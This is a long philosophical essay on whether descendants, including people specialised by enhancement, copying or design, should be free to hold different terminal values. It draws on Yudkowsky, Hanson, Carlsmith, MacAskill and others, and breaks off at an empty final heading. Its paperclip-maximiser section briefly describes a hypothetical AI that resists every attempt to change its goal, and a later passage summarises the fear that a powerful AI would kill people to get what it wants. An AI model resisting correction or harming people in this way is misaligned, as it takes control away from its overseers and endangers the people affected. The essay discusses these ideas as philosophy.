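# Should future people be allowed to differ in their morality if their shared community stays on a stable path?

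## What it means for values to differ within one community

Moral divergence is a growing difference between groups of people in what they consider right or worth pursuing. It is common in history. *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher's proposal for systematically studying how values may change, notes that most societies long ranked slaves and women below property-owning men, and that this view stopped being dominant only over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Similarly deep differences exist between communities today. Buddhist communities tend to play down the individual self and righteous anger, while Western liberal communities embrace both.

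People may one day specialise much further than they do now, in their minds and bodies as well as their jobs, and their morality may become more specialised too. The question is whether anyone should try to prevent this if their shared community keeps developing in an acceptable direction.

### How people might specialise, and why values might follow

Specialised people have abilities, roles or minds that fit particular tasks or ways of life. The most familiar way to create them is enhancement, where parents choose genes for a child or adults alter themselves. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects that people will probably be able to choose exactly which beliefs and preferences they have, so a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again.

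Copying people is a stranger route to specialisation. An upload, or brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to keep its memory and personality. Once one upload exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, as Bostrom (2003) points out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A whole profession might descend from a few people who were very good at it. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Gwern imagines clans of human clones that sort themselves over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them, because clones are cheaper to train and recruit for work their clan already does well. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful about the clans. He argues in *Cooperate or Specialize* that industrial societies had to weaken family clans so that people could change jobs, cities and colleagues, and that firms employing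 copied minds would have the same reason to avoid relying on any one clan. Copying makes extreme specialisation cheap, but the copies might live as a caste or scatter among strangers, whose values they would keep picking up.

Distance could have the same effect without any change to brains. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a series of Hanson's conversations. Hanson expects the first colonists to another star to end the era in which one civilisation can discuss together which changes to permit. Finally, minds could be designed from scratch with different values. Bostrom, discussing artificial minds, saw nothing implausible in a mind whose highest goal is to serve a particular person and which has no wish to rebel.

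Different abilities don't guarantee different values. A person can be good at surgery and care about what everyone else cares about. But occupations do shape character, and in some professions this is intended. The American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) describes a person who takes in the profession's values until they "act, think, and feel like a nurse". This is an aspiration and doesn't measure how much nurses actually change. *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (Nguyen and Bailey, 2025), an outline for a paper in progress, describes a mechanism in which training teaches people to notice certain reasons quickly, which tends to make them miss others. For example, someone practised in anger at injustice has less attention left for sympathy with the offender.

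At present, mixing between professions does a good deal to keep their values from diverging. Nurses go home, marry engineers and raise children who become lawyers. Each of the four routes weakens that mixing or lets people build in the professional temperament before birth.

### Role duties, means and ends

A defence lawyer and a nurse who behave very differently may want exactly the same kind of society. For example, a lawyer whose client has privately admitted to a stabbing keeps the secret and works for an acquittal. A nurse looking after the victim owes a primary commitment to whoever receives the care, according to the 2025 provisions listed in American Nurse, and would also treat the attacker if he came in bleeding.

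Philosophers call this role morality. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, define it as the moral obligations and permissions that go with a social role. Their example is the lawyer, who must be zealous and discreet and may advance a client's interests against worthier ones. When a reader asked Pogge (2006) whether the idea was merely an excuse, he replied that a role can make it right to disregard considerations that would otherwise weigh heavily. Richard Wasserstrom, whose 1975 article began the modern debate, already feared that the role makes a lawyer "at best systematically amoral". He and the role's defenders agree that equal concern for everybody matters, but they disagree about whether loyalty to one client fits with it.

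People also differ in instrumental values, the things they value as a means to something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. In principle, better information would resolve their disagreement. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so a shared desire for them is weak evidence that people have the same purposes.

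A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reaches the idea by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. The entry is about what really is good for its own sake, while a person's terminal values are what that person treats as good for its own sake, and people can be mistaken about that.

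Whether to permit moral differences becomes a hard question when people differ in their terminal values. The nurse can see why a decent society has defence lawyers, and the two sides on euthanasia can wait for evidence. But if one group values something for its own sake and another sees no value in it, there may be no further purpose to point to and no fact that either side has overlooked. Long reflection might still change one group's mind, though philosophers disagree about how often it would.

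These cases are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. Nguyen and Bailey distinguish dividing up the work towards an agreed goal from disagreeing about the goal, and they welcome some disagreement about goals. For example, one teacher thinks a plagiarist should be punished, and another wants a conversation and a second chance. Both would say they serve "the human good", so they may differ only in what they put first. If one of them came to see no point in mercy, the difference would be terminal. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, doubts that sorting these differences is worth attempting, because a professor, a lawyer, an athlete and a farmer value different things, and their ethical, practical and aesthetic values are mixed together. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, adds that people hardly know whether they want profits in order to be liked or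 want to be liked in order to profit.

Both are probably right about most people most of the time. We can still apply a rough test by taking away the further purpose and seeing whether the person carries on. Some people will carry on for a while out of habit, so the test takes time.

### Drift, progress and lock-in

Values also differ between generations. Value drift is change in terminal values that is not a response to better reasons or information. Hanson's *On Value Drift* uses the term more broadly to mean the growing distance between present and later values, whatever its cause, and compares the historical trend to a random walk with no obvious limit. Moral progress is change for the better, by whatever standard is correct.

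Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values holds for a very long time and nobody can correct it any more. Writers define it differently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson takes the term to mean a point after which the values that control actions stop changing. *What is lock-in?* compares several writers' definitions, including a stricter one from the physicist Jess Riedel, which requires a single artificial decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values never change.

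People can describe the same change in values as progress, drift, or lock-in. Chastity has lost much of its moral weight in the West since the 1960s, as Hopster (2022) observes in *Future value change*. Many people call that progress because they think the new values are better. Someone who still prizes chastity, and who thinks contraception and fashion caused the change without any help from argument, will call it drift. If a future society also edited its children so that none of them could ever feel the pull of the old norm, a critic who never cared for chastity could still object to the lock-in, because no one could go back. All three might be correct, since a society can arrive at better values by luck rather than for good reasons, and then be unable to leave them.

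The choice of standard matters because people tend to judge moral change by their own. In the discussion of *Future-proof ethics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that the past looks like moral progress only because morals moved towards ours, and that Confucians or Jains of earlier centuries would see decline. Some standards may still be better than others. In another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Hanson that most people of the past would come to endorse the end of slavery if they thought it over. His reply relies on what people would accept after reflection, a standard that belongs to neither period.

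### The paperclip maximiser

Some terminal values seem bad, not just unfamiliar. Bostrom imagined an artificial mind, far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any ill will, it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It resists every attempt to change its goal, because a mind that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom later stated the general principle, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone does not give anyone worthwhile goals.

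The example uses paperclips because hardly anyone has feelings about them, as the entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains, whereas people would have some sympathy from the start for a machine bent on curing cancer. An older test from the philosopher G. E. Moore shows what is wrong with the result. He advised asking whether a thing would be good if it existed quite alone. Paperclips in a universe without paper or readers fail this test, and we can see that without a complete theory of value. The AI researcher Katja Grace, talking with Hanson, says that a world where some number in a ledger grows and nothing else happens would lack whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is.

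Hanson calls the paperclip maximiser a cartoonish extreme and cannot picture the evolutionary setting that would favour one. This has some force as an objection to a forecast, but the thought experiment depends only on the possibility that a capable agent might care a great deal about something worthless. A paperclip-like goal is a simple goal that someone pursues without limit and whose fulfilment contains almost nothing that others value. The lack of limit matters as much as the worthlessness, because a man who counts blades of grass only on Sundays threatens nobody. Bostrom also describes a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable now but turns out to have permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

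### The members and the path

The values held by a community's members are distinct from the values that govern what the community as a whole does. A value trajectory is the path the governing values take over time. In Hanson's account, outcomes depend on what people prefer, how much power each of them has, and what the world allows. A change in the distribution of power therefore changes the trajectory, even if nobody has changed their mind.

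A stable path here means one that keeps to an acceptable direction and stays open to correction. It can include a lot of change. Members' values may be alike or different, and the path may be stable or unstable, which gives four combinations.

| | Stable path | Unstable path |
|---|---|---|
| **Members alike** | Monks live by one rule for centuries and amend it now and then after long debate. | A village of one faith follows a new preacher, all together, into a feud with its neighbours. |
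| **Members different** | Merchants, priests and sailors disagree about the good life but keep the same courts and elections. | Two peoples share a state and neither alters its values, but one grows much faster and rewrites the laws. |

The village shows that people who share everything can still go wrong together. The merchants, priests and sailors are the hopeful case. Amélie Rorty describes their situation in *Advantages of moral diversity*, where she says people needn't agree on how to interpret their common principles, provided those principles shape their habits and institutions well enough for practical cooperation. In the divided state, each people could pass any test of whether its values stay constant, and the community's path would still change direction.

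A hypothetical settlement some centuries from now has three callings. Carers raise the children and look after the sick. Explorers spend years away surveying distant places. Makers build the pumps, shelters and tools. Families have long chosen their children's traits to suit these callings, so carers notice distress early, explorers tolerate solitude well, and makers take unusual pleasure in finished things. One assembly divides the energy and materials among the three groups.

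Most disagreements between carers and makers are mild. A carer would spend spare energy on a clinic and a maker would spend it on a foundry, but each can say why the other's project matters. If they disagree about which would save more lives, they can find out. But after several generations, some makers come to value output for its own sake. When the storehouse already holds more pumps than the settlement could ever use, an ordinary maker stops and asks what else people need, while one of these makers starts on the next pump and feels that nothing is missing.

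Unlike paperclip maximisers, they love their children, keep their promises and stop when the assembly cuts their ration of steel. A dozen of them among thousands would hardly affect what the settlement does. But if they came to control most of its energy, its path could turn towards pumps even if no carer changed her mind.

People who want to pass on present human values closely would have the settlement raise its children so that no maker comes to love output in this way. Others would let descendants choose their own values, so they would leave the matter to the makers, as parents eventually do with grown children. Those who value moral diversity might be glad, within reason, that such people exist alongside carers and explorers. The remaining position would let the makers love output as long as they follow the rules that all three callings share.

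## The case for passing on present human values closely

The best-known argument for passing on present values closely comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He was thinking of powerful artificial minds, but he concluded that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever steers it has a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they criticise and revise their morals.

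### What descendants would need to inherit

Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts, and that some, such as boredom, are easy to overlook because nearly everyone has them. A mind that shared almost everything people care about except the wish not to repeat itself would find the best experience available and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it hadn't. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He also grants that people could lose some parts of their values and keep a worthwhile future. His argument requires only that there be a few parts whose loss would ruin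 everything else.

Yudkowsky then argues that a lost part of our values wouldn't come back. Even a very intelligent mind would see a problem with endlessly repeating itself only if it already cared about variety. He also argues that a successful mind wouldn't need human boredom, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. Only a limited amount of exploration is useful, since a mind that has found a good option usually does best by sticking with it. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty as an end in itself.

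The last premise concerns improvement. Telling whether a change from present morals is progress or merely random requires a standard. Yudkowsky holds that this standard exists physically in human brains and nowhere else. Many moral realists would disagree, since they think other minds could discover the same moral truths without inheriting anything from us. But if he is right and people failed to pass the standard on, nobody would be able to notice the loss.

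Yudkowsky would accept descendants who dropped present customs or even became incomprehensible to us. He would be content with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he can't empathise with, provided the chain of inheritance held. He counts the wish for a strange and wonderful future as itself a human value, which somebody has to hold and act on. For the settlement, then, the makers' odd tastes matter less than whether they could still recognise what a world full of pumps was missing.

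### What a small difference costs

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference. Each example removes a whole component of human value, but specialised people would more often keep all the components and weigh them differently.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill model how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. They treat that value as the product of separate factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth has an average score of 0.73, but the product is only about 0.03. If all five scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand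 reach about 0.48. If the factors were added instead, losing one of five would remove at most a fifth of the possible value.

A lot depends on whether the values of different goods multiply together. Sometimes they seem to, as when chronic pain spoils a life that is otherwise going well. It is less obvious that a world of free and happy people who were all rather alike would be nearly worthless. Moorhouse warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one needn't be barren. Our own world without any pain might be such a future.

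The model doesn't support keeping present values unchanged, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the world is already in a moral catastrophe, partly because farming gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives each year. They say one way a future could go wrong is for a society to successfully keep "early 21st century human" values and miss what longer reflection would have taught it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hand down Yudkowsky's standard for improvement, but much less reason to hand down today's opinions.

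In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when a slightly wrong set of values is ruinous. They study artificial agents, but their definitions would also fit any other powerful optimiser. A function *f* scores every possible state of the world by human values, and a function *g* scores it by the agent's values. The agent shifts probability towards the states it prefers. In one version, it multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by e^(*k·g(x)*), where *k* is its power, and rescales the results to total 1. As *k* grows without limit, almost all the probability ends up on the states that score highest by *g*. The values *g* are catastrophic if the expected human score then falls to its minimum, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

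The simplest example is a railway junction with two switches. Under human values, the four possible settings score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a collision. An agent that agrees about the other three settings but gives the collision a score of 1.0 will cause it. More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe, however many states there are.

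In another of their models, which comes closer to specialised people, the agent cares about everything that humans care about and always prefers more of each thing, but chooses its own trade-offs. A restaurant manager like this, who values both meals served and satisfied customers, might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. In the worst case, human value falls to its lowest level among the states where nobody can increase one good without reducing another. If all of those states are tolerable, sharing the full list of goods gives enough protection. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, Winter Cross's informal account of the results, adds that each item on the list could be one person's values. In that case, caring about everybody doesn't guarantee a compromise between them.

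These results show that ruinous values can exist, but not how likely they are, as Cross makes clear. One proof adds a very thin spike to the agent's values at the state humans like least, and a child's upbringing is unlikely to go wrong in that way.

Moral differences also do little harm if they are small for every possible world. Suppose two people, A and B, never differ by more than ε in how they score any possible world. Let *a* be A's favourite world and *b* be B's. Then A(*b*) ≥ B(*b*) − ε ≥ B(*a*) − ε ≥ A(*a*) − 2ε, so A loses at most 2ε if B's favourite world comes about instead of A's. The danger is that people may agree about familiar cases but disagree badly about unfamiliar ones. Cross accepts that a limit on the largest disagreement rules out the worst outcomes, but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit across every possible world.

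### Gradual change

The makers came to love output over several generations, and no one generation noticed much. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Value Deathism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that the gradual pace makes no difference. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and also Hanson, who had called it acceptable, if not ideal, for descendants' values to depart from ours. Nesov replies that if later people direct the whole future by other values, ours will have lost as much as if they had been replaced suddenly, though slow change is easier to mistake for business as usual.

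The title compares this attitude to a common way of thinking about death. People believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, so they persuade themselves that it is desirable. Nesov thinks people do the same with value drift, even though how bad it is doesn't depend on how hard it is to prevent. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if your highest goal were to square the circle and you learned that this was impossible, you should stop trying and even stop wanting to. That is good advice about effort, but it doesn't show that an unavoidable loss isn't bad.

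Nesov's claim about gradual change is more open to question, because people also change their values for good reasons. Another commenter pointed out that our ancestors disapproved of lending at interest but might have changed their minds if they had seen a modern economy. That change wouldn't be value drift as defined earlier.

The longest argument in the comments was about the word "optimised". Nesov reasoned that drift leaves the future less optimised, that a less optimised future is worse, and that drift is therefore bad more or less by definition. A critic asked whose values defined "optimised", since drift makes the future worse by the old values but better by the new ones. The critic was right that Nesov hadn't specified a standard. But people who choose their children's traits have to use some standard, and the only one they have is their own. Nesov's conclusion can therefore stand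 as advice to them, though a neutral observer wouldn't have to agree that drift is a loss.

Someone then proposed valuing any future that its inhabitants like, so long as their likes and dislikes developed from ours through honest change. Nesov replied that if you really value whatever they value, then you and they have the same values and nothing has drifted. If their values are different, then caring only about whether they like their situation leaves out everything else that matters to you, which he compared to claiming to value only happiness. Another reader pointed out that a world with nobody in it would pass the test.

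The example of the makers shows why the proposal is attractive but inadequate. Suppose each generation of makers chose freely, and the last is completely content living among its pumps. Their contentment and freedom both matter, but a carer could value both and still regret that nobody cares about music any more. Nesov's reply works against people who say they value only the inhabitants' approval, but not against those who count it as one good among several.

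Later in the discussion, participants separated a person's present moral views from whatever determines how those views would change under argument. They compared whatever determines the changes to a complicated program, and the present views to what somebody has learned so far about its output. In this analogy, moral progress means learning more of the output, and drift means altering the program. The distinction lets Nesov welcome a good deal of change, and he also allowed that a single authority could host agents with other preferences. But somebody could alter the program without changing any present opinion. The first makers bred to take pleasure in finished things might agree with the carers about everything, and only their grandchildren would find different arguments convincing.

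### Staying recognisably human

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to preserve humanness, which is broader than a set of values. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he argues that we can judge the future only while it remains recognisably human. Our idea of murder, for instance, does not clearly apply to a mind the size of a planet, or to a digital person who can make endless copies of herself. He also thinks that humanness is good in itself. The people of *Brave New World* are happy, but their drugs and their society prevent them from having human relationships. As a rough check, he suggests asking whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare and would still have something of his characters in it.

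Hoel's point about judgement gives us a reason to be careful with irreversible steps, but it can't show that an inhuman future would be bad. If our ethics doesn't apply to planetary minds, it can't condemn them. Yet Hoel condemns such futures. He writes that a merged mind would be a horror because it might amount to the murder of billions, and that a world of unconscious machines would be a horror because it would extinguish experience. Those are ordinary human judgements, and they seem to apply more widely than he says they can.

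Hoel's argument is stronger when applied to parents who choose their children's genes. A standard rule in evolutionary biology is that a gene for helping others spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the others are related to the helper, *b* is the benefit to them, and *c* is what the helper gives up. Following the biologist E. O. Wilson, Hoel adds a term for benefits to the whole group, which gives *rb* + *Be* > *c*. Parents designing their own child have little reason to accept that sacrifice for the group's sake. They may prefer intelligence to empathy, or athletic ability to bravery, and a community could breed out much of its kindness even though no family wanted that. In the settlement, carer families would keep choosing empathy because their work requires it, so the loss would be mainly in the other callings.

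Hoel admits that in his preferred future, where people stay human, they may keep racism and religious war and might commit another holocaust. One reader replied that human nature is the problem, and that editing out our tendency to discount distant harms would be a great improvement. Hoel answers that people love far more than they kill. The makers would probably satisfy him, because a woman who loves pumps and her daughters would still find plenty in *King Lear*. He would object far more to the incomprehensible galaxy that Yudkowsky is willing to accept.

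### Whether living people would pass the test

Carlsmith asks why the argument that value is fragile shouldn't also apply between humans, since its reasoning doesn't depend on a machine being involved. People with different values mostly agree in everyday life because they formed those values on much the same cases. A very powerful optimiser would search far beyond those cases, where the agreement may fail. The best possible world by one person's values might then be no better than a random arrangement of matter by another's.

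Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience for ever, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value, much as a paperclip maximiser would. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, get along well with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one. Egoists' aims conflict even more, since Bob wants everything for Bob and Sally wants it for Sally.

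If every small difference in values is ruinous, none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even our later selves, because a book or a love affair might change us slightly. Carlsmith thinks several of Yudkowsky's commitments lead toward this conclusion unless someone weakens at least one of them, though he doesn't believe it himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

One response is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect this, and Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

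It may be easier to give up the assumption that small differences always grow into large ones. Some differences stay small everywhere, and the 2ε limit applies to those. Some desires can also be satisfied. For example, a maker who wants ten thousand pumps and gains almost nothing from the next million will leave most of the steel for other people.

The assumption that one agent will optimise without limit is also doubtful. Carlsmith points out that people have never shared exactly the same values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from ruling as dictator. Cross and colleagues draw a similar lesson for machines and recommend designs such as the quantiliser, which chooses from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. Dividing power isn't enough by itself, because a world shared among staple maximisers and thumbtack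 maximisers would have no dictator but still little of value. People with better values would also need enough power to protect what they care about.

Finally, people can care about each other's values. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. A maker who was nice in this sense would have a reason to leave the clinics open even if she saw no point in them. But if she gave others' preferences only a little weight and wanted steel very much, she might still close them.

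Each of these ways of exempting living people from the argument also supports exempting descendants whose values differ from ours by a similar amount. A defender of close inheritance can reply that design might make a carer and a maker differ more than any two living people do, and that an editing mistake could delete a component entirely, as in Yudkowsky's examples. How much difference a community could absorb is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith expects that a great many humans would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser, but he doesn't try to say how much better.

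## The case for letting descendants choose their own values

Robin Hanson would let descendants become very unlike the people who produced them. He has argued this mostly about artificial minds, which he counts as descendants, but he thinks much the same reasoning applies to biological children. His case combines forecasts of how far values will change with claims about how people should respond. Even if all the forecasts came true, people could still disagree about whether the makers should be free to love output.

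### How far values move, and what moves them

In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, Hanson tells Katja Grace that people have changed their values on gender, family, work, religion and almost anything else they care about. He attributes most of these changes to circumstances. Farming rewarded values that foragers hadn't needed, such as obedience and respect for rank. Growing wealth has eased those pressures, so people now behave like farmers at work and like foragers outside it, where they travel, make art and expect a say in decisions. In his summary of the conversations, *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson writes that reason has had "only a modest influence" on past changes in values. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that arguments do change his values.

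In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, Hanson uses this history to make a forecast. He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times today's pace, one decade would bring as much change as five centuries do now. People would live to see descendants with very different values and more power than they had. The old could hope to retire on their investments, but Hanson admits that nothing guarantees it.

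The third assumption is the shakiest because it extrapolates from very few instances. Hanson tells Mowshowitz that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago and every quarter of a million years some 20,000 years ago. Values might also fail to keep up with such fast growth.

Even if Hanson is right that our descendants' values will drift, that doesn't make the drift acceptable. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith grants Hanson's facts for the sake of argument and supposes that future people, left alone, would come to resemble paperclip maximisers. Anyone who cares whether the future has value would then have a reason to control it more. Hanson can't simply answer that drift is unavoidable, because he fears that people will succeed in stopping it.

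### The price of preventing change

Hanson thinks that keeping descendants close to present values would take some form of global government, since places that refuse to change lose out to places that change. The government would also have to stop people from settling other stars, where nobody could supervise them. He expects such a civilisation to stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would prefer one that fills a million galaxies with beings who seem very weird to us. He also thinks progress could end less dramatically, if people start to see the future clearly and reject each change in turn. He argues that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming, and that the public more or less did vote against nuclear power when it thought it could picture a future built on it.

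This is a reason to permit divergence, but it counts mainly against complete control. The settlement's assembly could forbid parents to breed children for love of output and still let makers invent whatever they liked, without obviously slowing its growth. Grace also doubts that growth is worth having if it means securing enormous resources for descendants in whom people could see nothing of value. Hanson replies that the descendants would still be arguing about Plato and Aristotle. That would be reassuring, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that no fixed human core limits how far values can drift.

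Grace suggests waiting until people know more about how to influence future values. Hanson answers that people in 1960 wouldn't have learned much about computers by thinking about them for twenty years without building any. But parents can't scrap a child whose temperament turns out badly the way an engineer can scrap a bad computer.

### Partiality towards minds like ours

Hanson suspects that much of the resistance to strange descendants is partiality. In a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he compares it to a proposal that nobody should leave Earth, because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone at home. Once both populations exist, each may have reason to favour its own side. But before anyone has left, the future space people are as much our descendants as the future Earth people are. Hanson sees unfamiliar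 kinds of mind as another territory our descendants could expand into.

The analogy rests on a theory about which loyalties natural selection favours. Someone who promotes her family or region usually spreads her own genes or culture, so Hanson calls these fertile factions. Someone who promotes her own generation against later ones spreads neither, and he calls fighting one's descendants because they are strange "a huge evolutionary mistake". *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that he reaches this result by counting culture as genes. Machines may inherit human culture but not human DNA, so a person who resists them may be defending her genetic line against a cultural one. This objection matters for minds that people design from scratch, but it has little force against the makers, who inherit both DNA and culture.

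Evolution can't settle what anyone ought to do. In Lantz's paraphrase, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tells Hanson that only moral reasoning can settle which loyalties he should have. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson observes that people whose values reduce their own reproduction will have less influence on the future. This helps predict which values will become common, but a woman who would rather build bridges than have children can accept it without changing her mind.

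The blog post *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* suggests that wanting similar descendants may have begun as a means to power or reproduction and then become an end in itself. Its author doesn't think this makes the preference wrong, only harder to satisfy than Hanson's. The author adds that Hanson sounds more worried about alien values when he discusses the Amish and Orthodox Jews coming to dominate the world. Hanson also worries about cultural drift that lowers fertility. His tolerance seems to depend partly on whether he expects the new values to help a civilisation grow.

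Under the partiality argument, people who object to a difference still need a reason. Carlsmith accepts that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he points out that some differences do justify fear, such as Bob wanting to murder your children. A carer has a reason to object to the makers if she can show that nobody would look after the sick in a settlement they ran, but not if she only finds them strange.

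Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, challenges the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just published. As he summarises their book, we can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from the process that shaped it. For instance, one could hardly have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Minds that feel joy are also rare, so a powerful new mind will probably want something worthless and kill us to get it. Hanson objects that this reasoning would apply to any changed descendants. He imagines future people divided into a small group like us and a large group that selection has altered. By the book's reasoning, if we can't predict what the large group will want, we must expect it to kill the small one, and so we must prevent the change.

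Hanson treats that conclusion as absurd. But someone who fears drift as much as Nesov does might accept it, so Hanson needs to show which premise is false. He doubts that joy is rare, that past selection predicts nothing, and that all influence must come early and then end. On prediction, Falk Lieder, a reader of a repost, thought the taste for ice cream was foreseeable because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things, which new products could set off. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, replied that nobody could have foreseen poetry or monasticism that way.

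The timing of influence matters most for the settlement. The assembly can allow a change and respond to how it turns out if the three callings go on rewarding and discouraging one another's behaviour for generations, but not if breeding fixes a child's values for good.

### The ladder of abstraction

Even people who want to preserve something have to decide how broadly to define it. Hanson gives Grace the example of someone who loves a song. That person might accept losing the song as long as people still like hip hop, losing hip hop as long as they still like music, and even losing music as long as they enjoy something similar that is complex and difficult and allows for skill and expression. Each step permits more divergence, and Hanson can find no principle for where to stop.

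Grace holds that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. She would happily come to enjoy different foods, but she wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoys what she eats. Hanson doubts that people have clear views about less familiar cases. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he writes that people's values are detailed enough for the world they typically face but very vague about all the worlds they could face, and that most people would react to surface features if given a random choice from that larger set.

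He is probably right that nobody has precise views about remote substitutes for music, but vague preferences can still rule things out. A maker who spent years learning her craft and delights in a new design has something much like music, while a neighbour who wants only a higher count of identical pumps has nothing like it. A vague preference for something like music is therefore a reason to welcome the maker's difference, but not her neighbour's.

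Yudkowsky is nearly as high on the ladder as Hanson, and they disagree mainly about whether the things at the top are safe. Hanson expects some version of laughter, love and law to survive because they have functions, but Yudkowsky's argument about boredom counts against that kind of inference.

Grace also thinks that people's core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less than their instrumental ones. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. But they may have wanted to be happy without treating happiness as an ideal. If so, their core values changed less than what people praised.

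Grace's objection to a world where only a number grows is harder to answer. She objects that such a world would lack experience. Hanson suggests that experience might be easy to secure, because people would pay at least 5 per cent more for artificial assistants and cooks that had it. Grace suspects that some customers would prefer assistants that felt nothing. Customers would also struggle to check whether an assistant had experience, since Hanson himself holds that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. Even if they all paid extra, a world without experience would still be just as worthless, though less likely. The objection doesn't apply to the makers, who are biological and so almost certainly have experiences.

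When Mowshowitz presses him, Hanson accepts that some futures would be bad. Vast uniformity would disappoint him, because he hopes for many complex parts that interact. He would also regret having created successors if he would rather have seen humanity live a while longer and then go extinct. So even Hanson won't go all the way up the ladder, and he would probably reject a world full of identical pumps.

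### What ancestors would think of us

Hanson often points out that we are strange descendants too, and that we exist because our ancestors didn't foresee us and coordinate to prevent us. Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would recover from the shock of seeing our world, enjoy the long lives and good houses, and come to endorse most of our values on reflection. Hanson lists things they would hate, including our neglect of their gods, our rudeness to elders and our preference for romance over family duty. Mowshowitz replies that those practices mostly served prosperity and order, so a man who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons wouldn't mind stopping once those reasons were gone. Hanson answers that people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, nation or death as practical arrangements.

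The underlying disagreement is about how many of the old values were instrumental. A past visitor's reaction to the present might not settle it. Aaronson guesses that Plato would find the present ordinary after a decade here, but Plato might get used to us without agreeing with us.

We are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us keep their values, but Carlsmith points out that almost everyone is glad to have been created with their own values. If we set in motion a future full of people who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

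That argument for leaving descendants free works only if change tends to go where good reasons would have led. Hanson says that reasons have had little influence on change. The more he attributes change to circumstances, the less history supports his case, because he would be asking the Greeks to tolerate a future they might hate even after full reflection.

Mowshowitz would give a more limited permission. He would be mostly content with a galaxy where people kept the values of China in 2000 BC, because he thinks something about biological humans has held their values within tolerable bounds. His reasoning would also apply to the makers, unless their parents had bred that quality out of them.

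### Power over later generations

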